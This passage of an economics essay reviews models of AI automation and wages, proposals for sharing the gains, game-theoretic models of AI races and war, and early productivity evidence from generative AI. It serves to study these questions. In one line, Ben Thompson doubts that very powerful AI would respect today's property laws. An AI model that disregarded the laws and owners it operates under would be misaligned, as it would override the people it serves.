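When compute grows a thousandfold, output grows 500-fold and wages do not change. If the workers owned the compute equally, each would have an income of 10,010 instead of 10.

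The effect of better software on wages depends on how many jobs it improves. A program that halves the compute needed for one job roughly halves the pay in that job. But if software halves the compute needed for every job, each unit of compute also produces twice as much, and wages stay the same.

The limit may be years away. Restrepo cites estimates from 2023 that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹, which equals the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Labour's share would fall to a half only when computers matched the brains of eight billion people. Computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to reach that point, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year.

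### Whether average wages would be higher than today

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they earned before AGI. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses its resources to produce as much as possible, so their pay in the AI economy must be at least as high.

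The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone have to match the prices AI firms are willing to pay, which could take most of what they produce. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and land income would still rise. Workers who rent could still be worse off, because the land income goes to landowners.

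Restrepo's proof also starts from an economy with no computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation, because wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The proof therefore doesn't show that wages would be higher than they are today.

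The table below takes the same thousandfold rise in compute and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Wages | Labour share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's basic case | Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Land is also scarce and earns 5% of income | Down 27% | 0.1% |
| AI also does research | Up about tenfold | About 0.1% |
| AI is a good but imperfect substitute (elasticity of 2) | Up 16-fold | 3% |

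In the second row, landowners' income rises from 100 to about 36,700, and a tax of less than 1 percent of that gain would restore wages. The third row follows from Restrepo's extension to science, though he does not highlight it. In that extension, new technology makes both human work and compute more productive. With β at 3, the value used earlier for how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology improves about tenfold and wages rise with it. The last row reflects Trammell and Korinek's point that if people still do even slightly different work from machines, abundant machines make that work more valuable.

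Labour's share falls to almost nothing in every row, but wages range from a quarter lower to sixteen times higher, so a vanishing labour share is weak evidence that workers will be poor.

How workers fare during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, wages adjust gradually as compute becomes cheap enough to automate each task. If the limit is that nobody has yet written the right program, workers whose last remaining task still needs a person can earn a high premium, but they lose it as soon as someone writes the program.

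### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many economists doubt that machines could leave people without useful work, because of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, supposes that AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. An AI that spends an hour on care gives up 100 units of code to provide 10 units of care, or 10 units of code per unit of care. A person gives up only 1, so people have the comparative advantage in care even though AI is better at both jobs.

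This is a good reason to expect people will have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay. If an hour of human care replaces a tenth of an hour of AI time, a carer can earn up to 10 an hour when AI time costs 100 an hour, but at most 0.50 when it costs 5.

Restrepo disputes the idea that both sides will specialise. If AI did only the coding, the amount of code would keep growing while the number of people limited the amount of care. An economy that needs more of both would soon use some AI for care too. In Ricardo's example, only one of the two trading countries has to specialise, and a large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price. People can still work as carers, at a wage equal to the cost of the compute that would otherwise do their work.

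The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, even though horses had a comparative advantage too. Farmers stopped breeding horses when a horse's work was worth less than the cost of its feed, pasture and stable. Korinek and Stiglitz describe the human equivalent, in which a worker's output is worth less than the cost of living, so no employer can offer a wage the worker could live on. This could happen if demand from machines raised the price of land, food or energy. It does not happen in Restrepo's basic case, where no such resource is scarce.

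In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues ask whether machines will replace people as engines replaced horses. The answer in their model is a qualified yes. Over time, the machines can also impoverish the customers who buy their products.

The comparison with horses has limits. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses has not fallen towards zero, because people still like to ride and race them. Korinek similarly expects demand for human carers, athletes, clergy and overseers of AI. Unlike horses, people can also own things and vote. The comparison is most worrying for someone who owns nothing and whose work has no special appeal to buyers.

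### Piketty's argument in an automated world

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once machines can replace workers, they argue, extra capital no longer has this effect.

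They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest that income inequality might reach 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital, even with everyone saving at the same rate from then on. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

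Unequal saving would widen the gap further, and fast growth would speed this up. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 percent. After 30 years, the first family would be 1.8 times as rich as the second if returns were 5 percent a year, and about 20 times as rich if they were 30 percent. At 30 percent, the second family's wealth would still grow 66-fold, so the concern is inequality and power more than poverty.

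Trammell and Patel add that the best investments may be closed to small savers. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to equip cheap labour with better machines. They conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be worldwide because fast-growing capital can move quickly. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to shift the balance substantially at returns of 5 percent, but only a year at 100 percent.

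### Two replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, makes two objections. One is that labour's share reaches zero only under extreme conditions. Owners must find it worthwhile to keep adding machines, however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it, and savers want a return of 3 percent, every new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price each year. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing and labour keeps some share.

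This is a fair objection to a labour share of exactly zero. But Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 70 or 80 percent, which would be a huge change for people who own no capital. He also writes that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes, but in Restrepo's model they are, and workers still earn the value of the compute they save.

Albrecht also objects that workers would pay for the tax. Suppose savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax and the government takes half of capital's net return. Capital then has to earn 10 percent before tax, so firms use less of it. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where capital earns a third of income and 5 percent of it wears out each year, capital per worker eventually falls by 46 percent and wages by 18 percent. Even if workers receive all the tax revenue, they are about 5 percent worse off.

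That argument is strong while workers still need machines to be productive, but it is much weaker at full automation, where the wage is B however much capital there is. A tax would then slow growth without lowering wages. If owners earn 30 percent a year on their capital and reinvest nine tenths of it, a 10 percent tax on their income leaves the capital stock about half as large after 30 years as it would have been. People without capital would still be far better off with a tenth of that income than with none. The transition is the difficult period, because wages still depend on investment but many workers may already need help.

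The technology writer Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that a world in which robots can do everything would be so rich that nobody would need to own them. He also doubts that such powerful AI would respect today's property laws. He expects new work to appear, as it did when the share of Americans employed in farming fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later. He thinks people will pay for art, company and performances because a person provides them.

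The prediction about human company is plausible, and it matches the last row of the earlier table, where wages rise 16-fold. But his evidence for it is thin, consisting of the low ranking of an AI video app and his own experience as a podcaster. Also, even if goods are abundant and very cheap, someone with no capital and no work to sell can't buy them, so the first reply depends on the transfers that Trammell and Patel want to arrange.

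### Who finances automation

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, all saving comes from the wages of the young, so when automation lowers those wages, it also reduces its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, asked when automation could continue without workers' savings. They call this point "breakaway", and it comes when the owners of capital and AI save enough of their own income to maintain the machines and keep automating.

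Suppose workers earn 600 and save 5 percent of it, while owners earn 400 and save 30 percent. Further automation costs 140 a year. Owners save only 120, so the other 20 has to come from workers. If automation then raises the owners' income to 500 and cuts the workers' to 480, owners save 150 and can cover the full cost themselves, even though total income has fallen from 1,000 to 980.

Automation can therefore fund itself while making society poorer. Edhan and Hellman do not show that this would happen, because their model takes further automation as given. A competitive firm would normally reject a machine that produced less than the worker it replaced, unless taxes or something else distorted its costs. The assumption that owners save more is realistic. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence for it, and in Allen's account owners' higher saving ended Engels' pause. Automation is therefore less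 likely to run out of funds than Sachs and Kotlikoff feared, and workers have less power to slow it by withholding their savings.

Edhan and Hellman also show why jobs could disappear late and then quickly. Suppose a job has ten core tasks and needs a person as long as machines can't do at least one of them. If machines can do 95 percent of all tasks, spread at random across jobs, 40 percent of such jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99 percent, only about 10 percent of the jobs do. Pay in the remaining jobs may stay steady or rise while total pay collapses.

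### Ways to share the gains

Full automation passes the compensation test in most of these models, though not where it lowers total output or where other markets fail badly. The proposals for actually paying compensation have different requirements.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on land and resources | A way to value land separately from what stands on it | It can raise no more than resources earn, now about 5% of income |
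| Tax on capital | Similar rates in most large economies | Owners move their capital or save less |
| Flat tax on consumption, shared out equally | A rate that people expect to last | Ownership stays concentrated |
| Public fund | Assets acquired early, and rules for reinvesting | A government spends the fund or picks the wrong assets |
| Windfall pledge | A binding contract, signed before anyone knows who will win | The profits go to a firm that never signed |

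Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing land and other fixed resources because the tax doesn't reduce their supply. It would work best when workers most need help, because scarcity of these resources pushes wages below their old level. If resources stay plentiful, nearly all income goes to machine owners and the tax raises too little to limit inequality. A consumption tax could raise more. In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note that a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy, but they still prefer to tax capital to spread ownership and the power that comes with it.

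A public fund avoids the problem of taxing capital that can move, because the public already owns the assets. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. It matters a great deal when the fund acquires its assets. In the example where compute grows a thousandfold, a tenth of the compute at the start earns 1 a year for each worker. If the fund still owns a tenth after that growth, it earns 1,000 a year for each worker, a hundred times the wage, although it has to spend part of that on more compute to keep its share. Sachs and Kotlikoff's fund begins with an unexpected levy. Owners who expected it would have reason to save less or to hold other assets. A fund could also buy its assets on the market, or receive shares from AI firms in return for publicly funded research.

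In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed windfall pledges, in which a firm promises to give away part of any profits above some enormous level, such as 1 percent of world output (more than a trillion dollars a year). The promise costs little to make because few firms expect to earn so much, and it could benefit people in countries without any AI firms. But it covers only profits. If competition among AI firms is fierce, the gains may go to customers, chip makers or landowners instead, and the pledge would pay nothing. The pledge also has to bind a firm that may by then be richer than most governments.

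Other proposals would change market rules, such as Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestions to give workers shares in their companies and to shorten patents. Such changes need care because, in the model of Benzell and colleagues, forcing firms to share their technology openly can leave later generations worse off, while transfers aimed at particular skills and generations can protect them.

All but the pledges depend on governments that are willing to act, and Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour lost its economic importance, but only if people deliberately preserved it. The British weavers petitioned Parliament when their work was still valuable and got little. People whose work no longer mattered to output would have even less to bargain with, which is a reason to settle ownership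 before full automation.

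## From 2016: whether a much larger total makes rivals cooperate

A government can tax owners to share the gains from automation, but rival states have no authority above them, so a fair division has to be in their own interest. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could give them that interest. In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that rivals who expect a thousandfold increase in resources have little reason to fight over their shares. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia" and describes a future that almost everyone would prefer to the present.

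### A thousand times as much to divide

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024), an essay with the same title, gives a fuller version. Two parties each start with half of all resources, and their utility is the logarithm of what they hold. If the total grows a thousandfold and they keep equal shares, each gains ln 1,000, or 6.91, in utility. A party that took 90 percent of the new total would hold 1,800 times what it started with, a gain of 7.50.

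| Growth of the total | Gain from a fair half | Gain from taking 90% | Gain from being left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50 percent | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

The larger share is worth an extra 0.59 in every row, because 90 percent is 1.8 times as much as 50 percent. Growth therefore doesn't reduce the temptation to take the larger share, but it does change how much a party can lose by giving in, which Drexler put in the talk as "greed brings risk".

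Suppose a failed grab starts a conflict that destroys all the growth and leaves the grabber where it began. With thousandfold growth, grabbing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8 percent, since 0.59 is 8 percent of 7.50. With growth of 50 percent, it is worthwhile up to a 59 percent chance of failure. With no growth, accepting a fair half gains nothing, so grabbing is worthwhile at any chance of success.

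The result changes if the loser still shares in the growth. Suppose a failed grab leaves a party with 10 percent of the larger total. Grabbing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 27 percent, whether the total grows a thousandfold or not at all. Drexler's argument is therefore strong for wars that would wreck the economy, but weak for struggles that leave growth intact, such as a fight for control of a company.

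### Drexler's own caveats

Drexler thinks a logarithm understates how quickly extra money loses value. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is worth the same, but someone who now has $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

But the essay warns that the argument holds only if rivals make a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the parties look only one doubling ahead, each gains 0.69 in log wealth from a fair half, while a party that gets 90 percent gains 1.28. Trying to grab the larger share is then worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below about 46 percent. Gradual growth would give rivals many such occasions to fight.

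Some people also want high rank, which growth cannot give to everyone, though Drexler thinks great wealth would soften this. He calls the desire for power over others "problematic" and connects it with security. A state that fears its neighbour cares how strong the neighbour is, no matter how rich both become. Drexler believes AI could make defence reliable even between unequal powers, but says the subject needs more work.

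*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) assigns payoffs to the choices facing two great powers. If both seek only secure defences, each gets 95. If one seeks domination and the other doesn't, the first gets 100 and the second loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win, so at even odds each gets zero on average. Drexler concludes that well-informed powers with confidence in each other would cooperate.

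These numbers, though, form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Seeking domination yields 100 instead of 95 against a peaceful rival, and zero instead of −100 against an aggressive one. Shrinking the 5-point gain against a peaceful rival doesn't solve this, but inspection could. If a rival who detects the attempt responds in kind, seeking domination is the better choice only when the chance of escaping detection is above 95 percent.

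Drexler proposes this kind of inspection, but he expects institutions built to win wars to resist it, and each side to fear that the other will exploit any restraint. He also admits that the gap between 95 and 100 "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary".

### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Rivals may fight even when there is a deal both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a deal exists before almost any war, because fighting is costly. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from agreeing on such a deal, and found two main answers.

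One is private information. States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff or hide what they know. If both sides are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not have proved its strength without giving away its plans.

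A larger prize makes this problem worse if the costs of fighting stay the same. With $100 at stake, a deal is possible until each side puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, but with $1,000 at stake that limit falls to 52 percent. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the size of the prize makes no difference.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) proposes to address private information with an inspection system that confirms what weapons can do without revealing how they work.

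Fearon's other answer is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. In the $100 example, a deal can survive as long as striking first raises a state's chance of winning by less than 40 percentage points. With $1,000 at stake and the same costs, the limit is 4 points.

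The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### When growth shifts power

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that one mechanism is common to several kinds of war, including preventive wars and surprise attacks. Bargaining fails when a large, rapid shift in power is coming. The declining state would accept a generous share of future benefits, but the rising state cannot commit to providing it once it is strong.

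In an invented example, states A and B have a joint income of 100 now and will have a larger one later. A has a 70 percent chance of winning if they fight now, but only a 20 percent chance later, because B will have better AI. The winner takes everything from then on, but war destroys a fifth of it.

Once B is strong, it can expect to win 64 percent of the later income by fighting, so A can count on keeping at most 36 percent. The best peaceful offer that A can believe is all of today's income plus that 36 percent. Fighting now gives A an average of 56 percent of both today's income and the later income.

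| Later joint income | A's best outcome from peace | A's average from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 136 | 112 |
| 220 | 179 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 460 | 616 |

In the last row, both sides would do better than in a war if A got 700 and B got 400, but nobody can enforce a promise to divide the income that way. The larger future total causes the war here, because B can make concessions only out of today's income, while A's expected loss grows with tomorrow's income. Drexler's conclusion holds again if war would prevent the growth. If later income stayed at 100 after a war, A would get 112 from fighting and up to 460 from peace.

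Fearon doubts that AI would shift power this much between states with nuclear weapons. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it could destroy cities in return. Even enormous growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. Destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could not test the plan realistically first.

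This is a good reason to think the example exaggerates the danger between the United States and China. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. In the same volume, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage also warn that a state might attack because it wrongly expects a rival to escape nuclear retaliation.

### Rulers who prefer less growth

Commitment problems also arise within countries. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rulers may block new technology because it makes them easier to replace. Suppose a ruler takes 20 of a country's income of 100. New industry would double both but leave the ruler only a 40 percent chance of staying in power, so the ruler's expected take would fall to 16. The country could easily afford to pay the ruler 30 a year to step aside, but a new government would have little reason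 to keep paying.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while Britain and Germany industrialised. In their model, rulers block growth when they face limited competition but could still lose power. Foreign threats make rulers less likely to block growth, since a backward country may lose a war. Rivalry between states can therefore speed up growth, though it also makes growth more dangerous.

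AI could also make rulers more secure. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites have shared wealth and power partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines could replace both, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. In the worst case, which Carvalho presents as unlikely, people stop investing in skills, institutions break down and the expected surge in growth never comes. Still, this is a problem for Drexler's argument, because it requires every party to be able to inflict serious losses on anyone who attempts a grab, and people whom the powerful no longer need may be unable to do that.

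### Ten times the effort for the same prize

Sometimes rivals don't bargain at all and simply compete for a prize. Gordon Tullock gave the standard model of this in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With a prize V and a cost c for each unit of effort, a rival who makes effort x against an opponent's effort y expects

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

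When both rivals choose the effort that is best for them, each chooses V/(4c). Each therefore spends c × V/(4c), or a quarter of the prize, whatever the cost of effort.

Suppose the prize is 100 and automation cuts the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 0.1.

| Who has the cheaper method | Effort | Spending by each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 and 25 | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Only the first rival | 83 and 8 | 8 | 83 and 1 |
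| Both | 250 and 250 | 25 | 25 and 25 |

The first rival to automate gains a lot until the other catches up. Both then make ten times as much effort as before, but they spend the same amount and have the same chance of winning. If the new method costs 10 to acquire, both end up with 15 instead of 25, yet either would do worse by going without it while the other had it.

Spending rises in proportion to the prize, so two rivals use up half of it whatever its size, and ten use up 90 percent. Spending also rises if automation makes the outcome depend more heavily on effort. In Tullock's general version, a rival's chance of winning depends on effort raised to a power. Raising that power from 1 to 2 doubles spending, and the two rivals use up the whole prize.

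The model fits contests in which effort helps one side win but produces little that anyone else wants. Examples are lobbying for a single licence, suing over a fixed sum, advertising that only moves customers between brands, applying for a fixed number of jobs, and arms races in which each side's new weapons cancel out the other's. The model fits badly where firms compete through lower prices or better products, because customers then benefit from much of what the firms spend.

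Many contests have by-products, which multiply when automation lets rivals put in more effort. Suppose each unit of effort in the table brings other people a benefit of 0.1. Before automation the rivals' 50 units are worth 5 to others, and afterwards their 500 units are worth 50. The total net gain rises from 55 to 100, although the rivals are no better off. Research races can work this way when the losers' discoveries remain useful, and the Cold War space race produced weather and communications satellites. If each unit instead does 0.1 of harm, the total net gain falls from 45 to zero. An employer who has to read ten times as many machine-written applications is harmed in this way.

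### The race to build AI first

The race to build powerful AI may have both kinds of by-product, useful knowledge and a risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the risk of disaster. It was first published as a report and became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

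Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more. The table gives the chance of disaster with μ at 1.

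| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, Drexler's larger total lowers enmity. Suppose the winner takes 90 percent of a thousandfold increase and the loser gets 10 percent. If a disaster only put both back where they started, the loser's gain of 5.30 would be about 71 percent of the winner's 7.50, so enmity would be 0.29. With two teams that know each other's capability, the chance of disaster is then 26 percent, compared with 67 percent if the loser gained nothing. Even a very unequal division would therefore make the race much safer, though still dangerous, provided the teams believed in it beforehand.

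### When racing stops being the best response

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level once and cannot decide to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, lets two sides choose whether to build superintelligence at all. Write W for the value of winning, D for the harm of a disaster and q for its probability. Building alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D, while nothing happens if both pause. If the other side pauses, pausing is therefore better when

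q > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to pause if it can trust the other to pause, but wants to build if it can't. Only the fear of being left behind keeps such a race going, so inspection could end it. A larger prize makes a stag hunt less likely because it raises the threshold, which is 50 percent if winning is as good as a disaster is bad.

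Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. At low risk, the firms always race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, holding back is an equilibrium but racing at full speed is not.

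Fudenberg and Koh also found that cooperation is harder when firms can hide their progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress usually increases the danger. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they use the information to decide how much risk they need to take. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later, so they can use it to catch a rival that breaks a tacit agreement. AI companies make repeated decisions, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, which supports Drexler's emphasis on inspection.

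In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several competing companies supported the idea. On 29 September, five AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated that such an accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

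In Gan's model, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the model doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The companies' joint interest doesn't include the interests of customers who would have to wait, or of most of the people a catastrophe would harm.

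Comparing the policies is more useful. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company published its discoveries at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. No knowledge would be lost, because many companies can use the same idea at the same time. But the companies would give up the lead they are racing for, and foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

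## From 2022: measured gains from generative AI and forecasts of growth

The wealth that AI companies are competing for depends on how much their products add to the economy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have a few years of data on generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They have measured large gains on single tasks, smaller gains in finished products and very little so far in national statistics.

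### Single tasks

In one of the best-known early studies, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as an AI assistant was gradually introduced. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The best agents may have less to learn from such a tool. At the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time and the strongest fifth 18 percent, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

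The first draft of the customer-support study appeared in April 2023 and describes a tool that advised a person. AI can now do many whole tasks alone, so the 15 percent gain is weak evidence about the effect of current systems.

Early results for programmers conflicted. In some controlled experiments, AI sped up isolated tasks by 21 to 56 percent, but a 2025 trial by METR found that it made experienced developers 19 percent slower. Many developers refused to take part in a newer METR experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to time individual tasks. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

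### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

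AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers in the same month as a control. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using the tools, and the gain grew as they used them more. Two other statistical methods gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

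The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and AI came to review 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but nobody measured how much the extra code was worth.

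Most companies will probably gain less than this one, which put no limit on its developers' use of AI. By April it was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's pay. Many large firms also depend on old code, and the gain in older repositories was only 12 percent, with a wide margin of error, compared with 44 percent in those started since 2022.

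### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains into later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

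| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human work, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, the weak-link formula implies that making half of a product's costs free would raise output by only 26 percent.

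The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. Demirer and colleagues mention a similar pattern in publishing, where AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

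These data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI. He advised using smaller teams and moving people to the later stages, which suggests that part of the bottleneck is temporary.

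Averages across all programmers are lower still, because they include people who barely use the tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6 percent.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

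The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues published these answers in early 2026, so the answers don't reflect models released since then.

### The American economy in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study of national data by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI's effects on employment and productivity were small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Building data centres has had a clearer effect, sharply raising investment and pushing up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. The economists completed most of the analysis in June 2026, and later figures need similar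 caution.

In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This rules out a large, sudden jump from AI, but not a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point, because productivity growth varies by more than that for other reasons.

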